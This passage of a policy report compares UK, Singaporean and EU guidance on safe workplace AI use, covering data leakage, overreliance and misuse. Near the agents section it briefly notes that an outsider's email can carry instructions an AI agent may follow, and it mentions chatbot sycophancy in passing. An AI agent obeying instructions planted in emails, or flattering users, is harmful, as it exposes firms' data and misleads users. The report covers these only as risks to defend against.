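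The hub adds to the difficulty by requiring visitors to create an account before they can browse the catalogue. Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub*, a review by professional web writers, criticises the site for never answering a newcomer's basic question, "What will I actually learn?"

Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, a group of academics and campaigners, objected to who does the teaching. In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (2026), they reported that all 14 foundation courses came from large American organisations, which were "promoting and training on their platforms". That is slightly overstated, since Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, but the point about platforms stands. The group also argues that the courses train people to be better workers and consumers, but leave out what rights people have, how to negotiate over AI at work and whether to use it for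 a task at all.

When a company writes lessons on the everyday risks of its own chatbot, it has little reason to dwell on what happens to the text customers type, or to suggest that some jobs are better done without the chatbot. But the company knows its product's settings best, and a lesson that shows exactly which switch turns off data sharing would be more usable than most of what governments write. Such a lesson covers only one product, though. A worker who learns Google's settings and then uses a different tool at home has learned at best a habit of checking settings, and the benchmark doesn't require lessons to teach a rule that would work with any tool.

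### Errors in the catalogue

The 14 courses are a small part of the hub. In *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, a report for the education newspaper FE Week, Patel (2026) found that about 60% of the more than 590 courses in the catalogue charged a fee, despite the promise of free training. Most of these were from smaller providers, as only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon cost money. Many other entries only sent users to the provider's own site. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that the hub risked becoming "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

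The number of these courses that anyone checked matters more for safety. Several of the same campaigners put the number at 14 out of 595 in *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, published in Computer Weekly. They also alleged that some of the other courses were ten years old or no longer existed.

The best-documented error concerned copyright. The hub listed a one-hour course on AI and intellectual property by VinciWorks, a London e-learning firm. Lovelace reported in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* that the course taught learners about "fair use", an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and told them that AI output may fall within it. British law has no such doctrine, only narrower exceptions for set purposes. A UK designer who followed the course could therefore have broken the law while believing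 that a government website had cleared the work. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights who spotted the problem, said it was the only course on the hub that mentioned intellectual property concerns.

VinciWorks said it had written the course for a global audience, had no contract with the hub and had not been consulted before the hub linked to its material. It then edited the module to make clear that fair use is a US legal doctrine. DSIT took the course down within hours of Lovelace's questions and said it would review it "in line with our framework". Lovelace also asked whether anyone had reviewed the content before launch, which DSIT did not answer in its statement.

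Ministers and officials have otherwise defended the programme. Smith told FE Week that the agency had worked "rapidly" with technology companies to make sure the chosen courses had the quality employers need. That defence covers only the 14 chosen courses, not the other 580 or so. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in a written answer that the training would cover "responsible and ethical use of AI" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In April, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that the government had put £4 million into the hub contract, which also pays for research and outreach. She said officials would judge value for money by measures such as training uptake, better skills, time saved and increased AI adoption. None of the measures she listed would show whether learners had stopped pasting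 customer records into AI tools.

The Lords also asked where the hub keeps its own users' data. According to Lloyd's reply, also on Parallel Parliament, the public research body UKRI controls the data, PwC processes it, and a software company hosts it within the European Economic Area. Workers ought to ask who controls, processes and hosts their data before typing into any AI tool, and this would have made a good seventh skill.

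### What managers inside government are told

Civil servants got more thorough advice, and got it earlier. Government Communications, the part of the Cabinet Office that supports civil servants who deal with the press and public, built Assist, the first general-purpose generative AI tool approved for use across government. Staff in more than 200 organisations have used it. In June 2025 Government Communications published what it had learned in *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, which two behavioural scientists, Holly Marquez and Moira Nicolson, wrote for managers who introduce AI tools.

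Marquez and Nicolson are sceptical of warnings. Organisations usually protect themselves by improving the tool, putting a person in charge of checking it, or making users accept terms that promise they will check. The toolkit compares these terms to "may contain nuts" labels, which people with allergies often miss. It takes human checking seriously but describes how it can fail. In one invented example, Sarah, a manager, uses AI to score job applications, and her employer requires her to review each score. The tool gives a short, plausible-sounding reason for every score, so she changes nothing, and any bias in the tool gets through her review.

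Sarah checks the output, as learners are meant to under the Skills England benchmark, but this doesn't help because she has no independent way to judge it and assumes that her employer would not have supplied a bad tool. Another character, Nithya, checks a briefing for obvious errors under a tight deadline, and colleagues cite its remaining mistakes before anyone notices them. A third, Jordan, asks for evidence that a policy works and gets only supporting evidence. This last example covers sycophancy, which reviewers found missing from the American text-message course. The examples are thought experiments, which the team used because there were few real cases.

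The toolkit sorts risks into six categories, whose names can mislead. The one with "overreliance" in its name is mostly about replacing people with technology. Overreliance in the sense of acting on unchecked output comes under "quality assurance", where managers ask whether staff know enough about the subject to spot a mistake, whether deadlines will stop them from checking, and whether senior people might cut the team because they assume the tool can do the work.

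Managers then work through five steps:

1. Assemble a working group with varied skills.
2. List everything that could go wrong.
3. Rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
4. Decide how to measure and reduce the worst ones.
5. Keep reviewing them.

The most useful part is the Assist team's account of its second step, in which it read random samples of anonymised prompts from early users, interviewed some of them and asked how each use might backfire. Many people were summarising documents, for instance, so the team asked whether the tool did that well and, if not, whether they could improve it. The team identified more than 100 possible risks and cut them to 33 priorities. Each member took charge of one category, and the group still met for 45 minutes every fortnight to go over the risks.

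The toolkit mainly requires that whoever checks AI output has the expertise and time to judge it and the authority to object. Only a manager can provide these. Under the toolkit, managers should also tell staff which tasks need the most checking and train them repeatedly for their particular jobs. Training is mandatory for Assist.

By the five-part test, the toolkit is far stronger on overreliance than anything in AI Skills Boost. A colleague could see, for example, whether a manager had set aside time for checking. It covers the other risks in less depth. Misuse gets one line, "Ban and monitor malicious uses". Data leakage comes up mainly as something that people in a hurry forget, and the team wanted managers to look beyond data security, which other guidance covers. Assist is also a secure tool that the government built for its own staff, so using it provides much of the protection that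 a privacy lesson would have to provide elsewhere. The toolkit largely leaves out agents because it is for tools that people operate directly. The team describes its process in detail but gives no figures on whether Assist's users now make fewer mistakes.

The toolkit's method would work quite well in a small business, although the difference in resources is a reasonable objection to comparing the two. Government Communications could call on data scientists and behavioural researchers, and a letting agency with four staff cannot keep a register of 33 risks. But the agency's owner could spend half an hour looking at what staff asked a chatbot last week and deciding who has time to check a tenancy letter before it goes out. This exercise needs no technical knowledge, but nobody has adapted the toolkit in this way for AI Skills Boost.

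### Advice for small firms

Several public bodies offer small firms a good deal of material on AI. In October 2025, Skills England published three free tools for employers: a framework of AI skills by job level, a description of the stages firms go through in adopting AI, and a checklist for finding gaps in staff skills. The UK government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* presented them as supporting "wider and more responsible AI use". All three are mainly about readiness to adopt AI.

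The agency's own research suggests that owners want something more basic. Slater (2026) reports in *AI skills at work* that employers are unsure what safe and responsible use means, and that staff often learn by trial and error, from online videos or from colleagues. A UK government briefing on AI skills similarly found no shared understanding of what safe or appropriate use looks like in practice. The agency responded with PRIMES, a framework for training that is practical, reachable, integrated, modular, expandable and sustainable. None of the letters stands for safety, and the closest is "integrated", which includes linking training to a firm's governance.

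One of Slater's case studies suggests a better approach. Cast Consultancy, a smaller firm, brought in an AI tool for one task, preparing complex regulatory submissions, and trained staff on live projects to interpret and validate its output. Staff learned what a correct submission looked like, which the instruction to "check the output" doesn't explain.

The clearest advice on data leakage came from another part of government, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and businesses on security. In March 2023 it published a short post about ChatGPT and similar tools. The post advised people not to include sensitive information in queries to public chatbots, or submit anything that would cause problems if it became public, because the company running the chatbot can see and store the query. This advice passes the over-the-shoulder check and is about the right length for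 a 20-minute course, but Skills England left it out of a benchmark it wrote nearly three years later.

The data protection regulator treats the same risk as a legal matter. A firm that puts customers' personal details into a chatbot is still responsible for them and needs a lawful reason to share them. The regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, updated in 2023, is thorough but written mainly for compliance staff and technical specialists. A firm with neither will find the cyber centre's two sentences more useful, if it knows to look for them.

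In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, the department that created the programme. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office. AI strategy is now in the same department as the people who wrote the toolkit, which could make it easier to include their advice in public training.

A small pilot in Barnsley, in the north of England, comes closest to doing so. In November the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced just over £800,000 for four local training projects. In one, the security firm Optimise Cyber Solutions and a training company will help 20 small businesses to adopt AI "safely, confidently and effectively". In another, the firm Atheni will train 140 people in manufacturing, engineering and construction to use AI built around their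 companies' own documents, for work that includes tenders and safety paperwork. The second project needs the first one's expertise at least as much as the 20 businesses do, because it connects AI to confidential prices and uses it for documents that protect people from injury on building sites. The announcement doesn't mention any plan for the two projects to share that expertise.

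## What do Singapore's playbooks and advisories say?

Singapore's government publishes separate guidance for almost everyone who deals with AI, including firms that adopt it, people who chat with it, companies that run public chatbots and engineers who secure AI agents. Much of the advice on data leakage and overreliance is clear and specific, but the clearest of it is not in the playbook for firms, so a small company could follow the main adoption programme closely and never see it.

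That programme, the National AI Impact Programme, aims to help 10,000 firms adopt AI and 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual" (fluent in AI and able to apply it in their own field) over three years. The worker target is a hundredth of Britain's, but fluency should take much longer to achieve than a short online course takes to complete. Grants, tax deductions and free AI tools support the same goals. According to The Edge Singapore, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 23.5% in 2025.

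The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and two workforce agencies wrote the programme's guide for firms, the *AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook*, which came out on 21 May 2026. IMDA promotes digital technology and regulates telecoms and media. Rajah & Tann's *New AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook Developed to Guide Digital Leaders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guide's intended readers as "digitally progressive enterprises". But beginners can use it too, because the playbook's lowest level describes a firm with no AI strategy, no training and scattered data.

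### Five dimensions, four levels

The playbook starts with a self-assessment that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Firms rate themselves from level 1 to level 4 on five dimensions of readiness.

| Dimension | What the firm judges | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy & Leadership | Whether leaders drive AI and tie it to business goals | "Not on our agenda yet" | "AI drives how we compete" |
| Talent & Culture | Whether staff have the skills and roles to use AI | "Nobody owns AI here" | "AI talent is strategic" |
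| Data & Governance | Whether data is in good order and under control | "Our data is scattered" | "Data is a strategic asset" |
| Tech Deployment & Integration | Whether AI tools connect to everyday work | "We use basic tools in silos" | "AI is how we build products" |
| Value Creation | Whether AI produces results the firm can measure | "AI impact is not yet measured" | "AI is driving growth and competitive advantage" |

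Each level has three or four short descriptions, and a firm ticks those that fit. Two or more ticks usually place it at that level. IMDA tells firms that fall between two levels to choose the higher one because "This means you are progressing." The firm then turns to the matching page, which lists priority actions and links to courses, grants and other guides. At the end, IMDA asks the firm to pick two or three actions for the next three months and to repeat the assessment after six months.

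### A renovation firm at level 1

A hypothetical renovation company with ten staff keeps quotations on one employee's laptop and customers' addresses in a phone chat. Two office staff use a free chatbot to write to customers, but nobody has said anything about AI. Under Data & Governance, the owner ticks all four descriptions at level 1: fragmented data, no central storage, no AI policies and no data training.

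IMDA gives the firm five actions:

1. Audit its data to learn what it has, where it is and whether it is reliable.
2. Set up basic cloud storage.
3. Write "a simple AI use policy so staff know what is allowed".
4. Give staff basic data training.
5. Seek advice on skills.

Putting the policy at the first level is sensible, and the American text-message course has nothing like it. But IMDA does not explain what the policy should contain, so the owner has to work out whether staff may paste a customer's address into the chatbot and who checks a quotation that AI has drafted.

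The instruction to assess the risks of each AI tool before deploying it comes at level 2. Formal audits, and stronger security "as more sensitive data is used", come at level 3. This order would be fine if the firm adopted AI only after working through the levels, but other dimensions tell it to start using AI at level 1. Under Tech Deployment, IMDA tells a level 1 firm to find two or three workflows where AI could make an immediate difference, and under Value Creation, to run a pilot and measure cost, time saved or revenue. The renovation firm could therefore be putting customers' floor plans into an AI tool before it reaches the page on risk assessment. IMDA reduces the danger by recommending "approved, ready-to-use AI tools", and the page links to a grant for software that the government has already vetted, but the firm could still give a vetted tool information it had no right to share.

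The rule about choosing the higher level makes this worse in one respect. Suppose that after six months the firm has moved its files to the cloud and begun to collect customer details on a standard form, but has no AI policy and has trained nobody. It then has two ticks at level 1 and two at level 2, so IMDA tells it to choose level 2, which is summarised as "acceptable use AI policy established". Writing the missing policy is not among the actions at level 2, although a careful owner might think of it under "clear data governance rules". Choosing the higher level does mean that the firm carries out the risk assessment sooner. Rounding up is harmless encouragement for the strategy or value dimensions. For governance, a firm would do better to round down, since repeating a basic precaution takes only an hour or so and missing one could lead to a leak.

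The policy is also only one of 22 actions for a firm at level 1 in every dimension, which should start with two or three. Only three of the 22 are about using AI safely or within rules: the policy, the advice to begin with approved tools, and "clear guidance" for staff on using tools consistently and safely. IMDA's closing advice on getting from level 1 to level 2 is to identify a real business problem, run a pilot, win leadership support and measure the outcome. It does not mention the policy.

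By the five-part test, the playbook barely covers the three everyday risks. It doesn't mention misuse, and it covers data leakage only in general terms such as security and privacy. Its one mention of "over-reliance" is about firms that depend too much on outside vendors and off-the-shelf tools. The playbook has no advice to check AI output. Agents appear at level 4, as something to deploy. However, IMDA describes the playbook as a tool for matching firms with support, so the safety content may be in the linked documents.

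### The playbook behind the links

The most important link for safety at level 1 is to the GenAI Playbook for Enterprises. Level 1 also links to Data Protection Essentials, a basic standard, not specific to AI, for securing data and responding to breaches.

A minister announced the GenAI Playbook in March 2025. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore Infocomm Media Development Authority unveils GenAI initiatives to propel AI adoption*, lists the playbook's contents as the benefits of generative AI, issues to consider when implementing it, and risks. GovInsider's *IMDA to launch two initiatives to help industry adopt AI* mentions the benefits and describes a companion tool, the GenAI Navigator, which recommends AI products to smaller firms.

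These descriptions do poorly on the five-part test. They mention risks but name none of the three, and they don't mention AI agents. They contain no instruction that a colleague could see someone follow. They put benefits first, though the playbook's own order may differ. Reading the playbook is optional, and the IMDA web page that introduces it, *Generative AI (GenAI)*, tells firms only that they "may refer to" it for guidance. The playbook itself may well be more precise, but an owner who wants a model AI policy can't tell from the descriptions whether it contains one.

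The link appears at level 1 under all five dimensions except Tech Deployment, where the firm picks its tools.

The web page offers more to larger firms. It describes a scheme for companies with their own technical staff. One suggested use is an assistant that uses a firm's documents, emails and contracts to answer questions "with permissions awareness", which presumably means that employees can't use it to read files they couldn't open themselves. Firms with sensitive data can also run AI on their own premises. Both measures protect against leakage, but the renovation firm would not qualify for the scheme because it has no technical staff.

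Lawyers have more detailed guidance. Mondaq's *Singapore's Guide on Generative AI in the Legal Sector* reports that under a separate guide for the profession, legal teams, not vendors, remain responsible for AI output. They should also ask vendors whether the AI company may use what they type for training. This is the opposite of the US Small Business Administration's advice on paid software, and it would suit a renovation firm as well as a law firm.

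### The joint advisory

On 28 July 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and IMDA published *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, two pages of advice on protecting your information, verifying what AI gives you, and keeping healthy boundaries. It is the best short piece of everyday safety content among the Singaporean documents.

The section on information comes first. In it, CSA and IMDA acknowledge that people share more to get better answers, the habit that the American course encouraged as a "power move". They tell users to keep back their full name, address, national identity number, and financial or medical records. Workplace information and confidential business data "should also never be provided to Gen AI tools without proper authorisation". The agencies advise users to assume that the company behind the tool can read their conversations and may train AI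 models on them, unless the terms of service show otherwise. They also warn about unofficial apps and browser extensions, and tell users to be suspicious of an app that wants access to the camera or their location for no clear reason.

A colleague watching someone work could check nearly all of this. "Proper authorisation" is harder to check because nobody at the renovation firm has decided who may authorise what. The firm would need the simple AI policy to settle that, but the playbook's scoring might lead it to skip the policy.

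The agencies explain that AI can invent references, quotations and statistics that look credible. They advise users to compare the output with trusted sources such as government websites, consult a professional on health or legal questions, and pause before acting on the material or sharing it. Unlike the American course, this advice specifies what to check the output against. The agencies are less helpful on reporting, because they tell users to report harmful content to "the respective authority" without naming one.

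The third part covers more than the overreliance that the British and American programmes address. CSA and IMDA warn that a chatbot can start to seem like an understanding friend, although its apparent empathy comes from pattern recognition. They say younger people may become emotionally dependent on chatbots and put less effort into real relationships, so parents should explain how the two differ. Emotional dependence differs somewhat from overreliance, but each probably makes the other worse, since people seldom check what a friend tells them. The agencies also distinguish tasks to delegate, such as planning a trip itinerary, from those to keep, such as making important life decisions, and they warn students that they could lose skills they stop practising. They don't discuss sycophancy, but their reading list includes a Time article on AI flattery.

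The advisory does not warn users against misusing AI to impersonate someone, fake a recording, cheat or harass. Users appear only as possible victims, whose stolen details might help a scammer or who might come across manipulative content. Even for victims, the advice on checking is mostly about answers from the user's own chatbot, so it would be little help to a parent who received a cloned voice or a fake recording of a school principal. The closest the advisory comes to addressing wrongdoing by users is a link to an infographic on copyright. The agencies may have left misuse out because it is easier to keep a friendly tone in a leaflet that asks people to protect themselves than in one that lists offences, but one sentence against faking other people would still have fitted. The advisory also doesn't cover AI agents, although its advice on excessive app permissions would be a good start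 for anyone deciding what an agent may open.

IMDA also issued the advice as a one-page infographic, which is the version many people will read. It keeps the points about false content, government websites and emotional boundaries, and adds passwords to the list of things not to share. But it omits the sentence about workplace information, which was the most important line for someone using a free chatbot at the office.

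Although the advisory is for individuals, Baker McKenzie recommends that employers use it to review their own AI policies and training. The advice is sound, but it reaches the clients and readers of a large law firm, who probably need it less than the renovation firm does.

### Personal data and the chatbot label

On 20 July, a week before the advisory, the government released two sets of guidelines for organisations. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator, issued one on personal data in generative AI, and IMDA issued the other on transparency for chatbots.

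The PDPC guidelines are advisory, but as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026) explains, they interpret duties that already bind organisations under the Personal Data Protection Act. Nothing else described here has comparable legal backing. The main change is that an organisation that needs people's consent to train or fine-tune a large AI model on their data can no longer rely on a general notice about "new product development". According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI, digital twin technology* (2026), it has to explain what data it will use, how and why, and how people can refuse or withdraw consent.

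Most of this concerns companies that build AI, and the renovation firm doesn't build it. But the guidelines also cover the data that users type into AI tools, and they divide responsibility for protecting it. According to DSCI (2026), an earlier draft shared the duties among companies that provide models, build systems on them or deploy those systems. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot would need to know which of these roles it has. On the same day, PDPC updated its general guide to protecting data in computer systems, adding practices for adopting AI and case studies drawn from past breaches. That guide is probably closer to what a small firm needs, since it covers ordinary office systems.

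In its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, IMDA asks companies to publish an "info card" for each public chatbot, covering what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. Each of these sections should include at least one "substantive disclosure", which IMDA defines as a specific statement that users can act on. For example, a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors, so users should verify its answers before important decisions, counts as substantive, but "We take safety seriously" does not. This standard is close to the second question of the five-part test, and IMDA applies it more strictly to companies' chatbots than to its own playbook.

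IMDA justifies the card with examples of overreliance. In 2025 a person was hospitalised after following a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and several lawyers have cited invented cases, as the Australian lawyer did. Worries about data, including confidentiality at work, were among the most common in IMDA's interviews with local users.

The guidelines nevertheless exclude chatbots that a company runs only for its own staff. There is some logic in this, since employers can instruct staff directly. But a good card on a public chatbot would also reach people who use it at work, even if their manager had not thought about AI. The renovation firm would be responsible for a card only if it put a chatbot on its website.

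The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared the info card to a medicine label, though the card, unlike a medicine label, is voluntary. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, two banks, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe have committed to introducing cards within a year. In September a member of parliament asked whether the government would require disclosure for sensitive uses such as healthcare or services for children. In its written answer, MDDI (2026), the ministry called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and listed factors it would consider, including the kinds of harm that may arise and how well existing measures work, but it did not commit to a requirement.

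### Guidance on agents

On 17 June 2026, CSA published an addendum on AI agents to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026), an organisation using the addendum's method maps each step of the agent's work, looks for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness, and then chooses controls from a list that covers the system from development onwards. The worked examples include coding assistants, automated client sign-up and fraud detection, at different levels of independence.

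This goes well beyond the American and British programmes, whose public courses don't cover agents. But CSA wrote it for "system owners", and its examples suggest organisations with security staff. IMDA's playbook similarly places agents at level 4, after a firm has its own AI team, though software companies already offer agents to much smaller firms, as Perplexity has done with the US Small Business Administration. IMDA also tells firms at level 2 to "connect AI tools to your internal systems", such as customer and staff records, which can expose data in bulk well before a firm reaches the level for agents.

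A simple version of CSA's mapping would suit a ten-person company. Before linking an agent to the office mailbox, the owner could write down what the agent can read, what it can send or delete without asking, and which outsiders can send it text. The last item matters because a stranger's email can contain instructions that the agent may follow.

### What the firm would come across

The table follows the renovation firm through the playbook and its links.

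| Guidance | Written for | How the firm would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook | Firms adopting AI | It starts here |
| GenAI Playbook for Enterprises | Firms adopting generative AI | By a link at level 1 |
| Data Protection Essentials | Organisations that hold personal data | By a link under Data & Governance |
| Joint advisory | Individuals | By looking for it, or from an employee who has seen it |
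| Personal data guidelines | Organisations that develop or deploy generative AI | By looking for them, or from a lawyer |
| Updated data protection guide | Organisations with computer systems | By looking for it |
| Chatbot transparency guidelines | Companies with public chatbots | By looking for them; staff may see other companies' info cards |
| Addendum on agents | Owners of AI systems | By looking for it |

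The five documents the firm would have to look for all came out in June or July 2026, after the playbook, so IMDA could not have linked to them at launch. IMDA has promised to update the playbook as the technology changes. The easiest improvement would be to link to the joint advisory next to the line about a simple AI use policy. The two-page advisory contains most of what that policy needs, apart from a rule on misuse and the name of the person who can authorise exceptions.

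## Does EU law put more safety content into European programmes?

Since February 2025, EU law has required every organisation that uses AI at work to take some action on its staff's AI literacy. The American literacy framework, the British benchmark and Singapore's playbook are all voluntary. The EU duty makes some training compulsory but leaves the content almost entirely to the employer. Most of the official material about the duty explains the law, and much less of it warns about misuse, data leakage or overreliance.

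### What Article 4 first required

The duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns particular kinds of system. It bans a few uses and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 4 is much broader, covering ordinary chatbots and organisations of any size that develop or sell AI systems ("providers") or use them for work ("deployers"). Someone who uses a chatbot only in private life has no duty under it.

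Article 4 of the Act originally required firms to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else using AI on their behalf, such as contractors, as quoted in a May 2025 post on the law blog Data Protection Report. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and the harm it can cause. It does not define "sufficient", and Article 4 does not mention any particular risk.

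The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave firms a little more detail in its 2025 *AI literacy questions and answers*. It said that simply asking staff to read a tool's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and that high-risk systems might call for further measures. Each country's market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, handle enforcement.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the duty

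On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed removing firms' duty to provide AI literacy. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act, would instead have required the Commission and the member states to encourage firms to provide it. Only organisations using high-risk systems would have kept a training duty.

The Commission argued that one rule could not suit every kind of organisation, and that the duty added to the compliance burden, particularly for small firms. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but that figure covers the whole package. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for Article 4, where there was a real choice between binding firms and encouraging them.

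The European Parliament rejected the Commission's version in March 2026 and proposed keeping the duty in a weaker form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The final text follows Parliament's proposal almost word for word. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and it came into force three days later.

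| | Original Article 4 | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Applied from 2 February 2025 | 19 November 2025 | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| What firms must do | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy | Nothing, unless they use high-risk systems | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| What standard staff must reach | "Sufficient", undefined | None | No specific level for any individual |
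| What governments must do | Nothing under Article 4 | Encourage firms | Support firms, especially small ones; the Commission must also publish practical examples |

The change matters for firms, but less than it seems to, because the original duty already required only best efforts and nobody had said what level of AI literacy was sufficient. A payroll clerk might take a course and still paste salaries into a chatbot. Under the old text, an inspector could have argued that the employer had not done enough to bring the clerk up to a sufficient level, whereas now the employer can cite the course in its defence.

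The duty on governments is new and may matter more in the long run. The Commission now has to publish examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, has to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The examples and recommendations could cover the three everyday risks, but they don't have to.

### Where the Act deals with the three risks

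Other parts of EU law cover the three risks in more detail than Article 4 does. On misuse, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers if their system is intended to generate such material, or if it is a foreseeable result and they have not built in reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. It also applies to deployers who use a system to generate it.

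The ban protects people whether or not users have read any advice, which makes it stronger than most safety content, but it is narrow. It would not have covered the faked recording of the Pikesville principal, which contained racist remarks but nothing sexual. A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

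On overreliance, the Act is more precise than any of the American or British public courses. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to AI suggestions, which worried GAO's panel of experts. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The British toolkit for managers reaches a similar conclusion, and the rule would cover the toolkit's invented manager, Sarah, who approved every score that an AI tool gave to job applicants. But the Omnibus has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules will not apply when a clerk asks a general chatbot to summarise a contract.

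Data leakage falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which the Omnibus leaves in place for personal data. As in Britain, a firm needs a lawful basis for putting customers' details into a chatbot, regardless of what it has taught its staff about AI. Privacy law does not protect trade secrets and other confidential business information unless they include personal data.

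The strictest duties therefore apply to particular systems or come from a law other than the AI Act. Article 4 of the Act does cover office workers who use an ordinary chatbot, but it lets the employer decide which risks to teach.

### The Commission as promoter

The Commission also wants many more firms to use AI. Its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published in October, encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", much as the White House called for a "try-first" culture. The Commission noted that only 13.5% of EU businesses, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, used AI, and said it was mobilising about €1 billion from existing funds. It advises firms to take up AI "while evaluating its potential benefits and risks", but this advice comes without a method for evaluating them.

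The plans for hospitals are more concrete. A new network of experts will write playbooks on introducing AI in healthcare, with guidelines on checking that a tool performs well in the hospital that uses it and on monitoring it afterwards. Local checks address overreliance directly, because a tool that read scans accurately where its makers tested it may do worse elsewhere. A small accountancy practice could do a much simpler check by running a tool on last year's accounts, for which the practice already knows the right answers.

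The Commission promises the wider workforce training suited to each sector and job. An AI Skills Academy will gather courses from EU-funded projects in one place. Britain's AI Skills Hub shows the risk of this approach, since a large catalogue helps people only if somebody checks its courses.

### What a small firm finds at a hub

Small firms are most likely to encounter the EU's adoption programme through its co-funded advisory centres, the European Digital Innovation Hubs. In June 2025 the EDIH Network (2025) counted 168 hubs across every member state and ten other countries. They let firms test technology before buying it, and offer training, help finding finance, and introductions to other firms.

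If an accountancy practice with eight staff wanted to use AI for client letters, a hub adviser would probably begin with the digital maturity assessment, a questionnaire used widely across the network. It scores a firm on six dimensions, one covering data management and security and another covering automation and AI. The practice could then try out a tool with the adviser's help.

Advice on risk is not a separate service, so what the practice hears about the three risks will depend on the adviser and on what it thinks to ask. Testing before buying is the best opportunity for such advice. An adviser who sees someone paste a real client's tax return into a trial version can step in immediately, which a playbook cannot do. The adviser could also ask the practice to try the tool on cases it has already solved. But the test may equally well be used only to show how much time the tool saves.

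The hubs are also moving towards promotion. According to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy Enhancing opportunities for European startups and SMEs*, they will become "AI experience centres" and match European AI companies with organisations that want to use AI. The Commission planned to invite companies to share their AI models with the hubs, which would then promote them in critical sectors. This arrangement could help a firm find a European tool with good data terms. But it also gives the adviser a product to recommend, and therefore a reason not to dwell on tasks the firm would do better without that product.

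Evaluators have paid little attention to the hubs' safety advice. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that evaluated the wider EU programme that funds the hubs, credits the programme with benefits such as better networking and market positioning. The problems it lists are that too few people know about the programme, that regional, national and European money is hard to combine, and that security restrictions create administrative work. These findings concern access and management, so a hub could do well on both and still help a firm adopt a chatbot without any rule about client data.

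### Forty examples and a help desk

The Commission also has a repository of more than 40 AI literacy practices, which the EU's AI Office gathered from other organisations through two surveys in 2024 and 2025. They include courses, workshops and peer learning at companies and public bodies. One comes from a hub where Spain's AIR Institute has promoted AI literacy since 2023. The EDIH Network announced a redesigned, multilingual version of the repository on 19 November 2025. On the same day, the Commission proposed to exempt most firms from the duty that the repository was meant to help them meet.

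In *AI talent, skills and literacy*, the Commission warns that copying a practice does not create a presumption that a firm complies with Article 4. It checks only that each practice meets minimum criteria of transparency and reliability, and does not endorse or evaluate any of them. That is a fair legal position, but it gives the accountancy firm 40 examples with no indication of which ones prevented leaks of client records. The new duty to publish "practical examples of how to comply" gives the Commission a reason to be more selective.

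Firms with questions about the law can go to the AI Act Service Desk, whose website brings together guidelines, webinars, technical standards and lists of national authorities. A firm can find out there whether its software counts as high-risk under the Act, but not whether the software's answers are reliable.

The Commission's planned guidance has the same emphasis. When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission listed 12 pieces of guidance in preparation, on subjects such as classifying high-risk systems, reporting serious incidents, dividing responsibility between suppliers, and the relationship between the AI Act and other laws. All 12 explain legal obligations. The guidance on high-risk requirements will have to cover human oversight, and therefore overreliance on AI, and joint guidelines with the data protection authorities will touch on personal data. But none is meant for a worker deciding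 whether to trust an AI summary or paste a spreadsheet into an AI tool.

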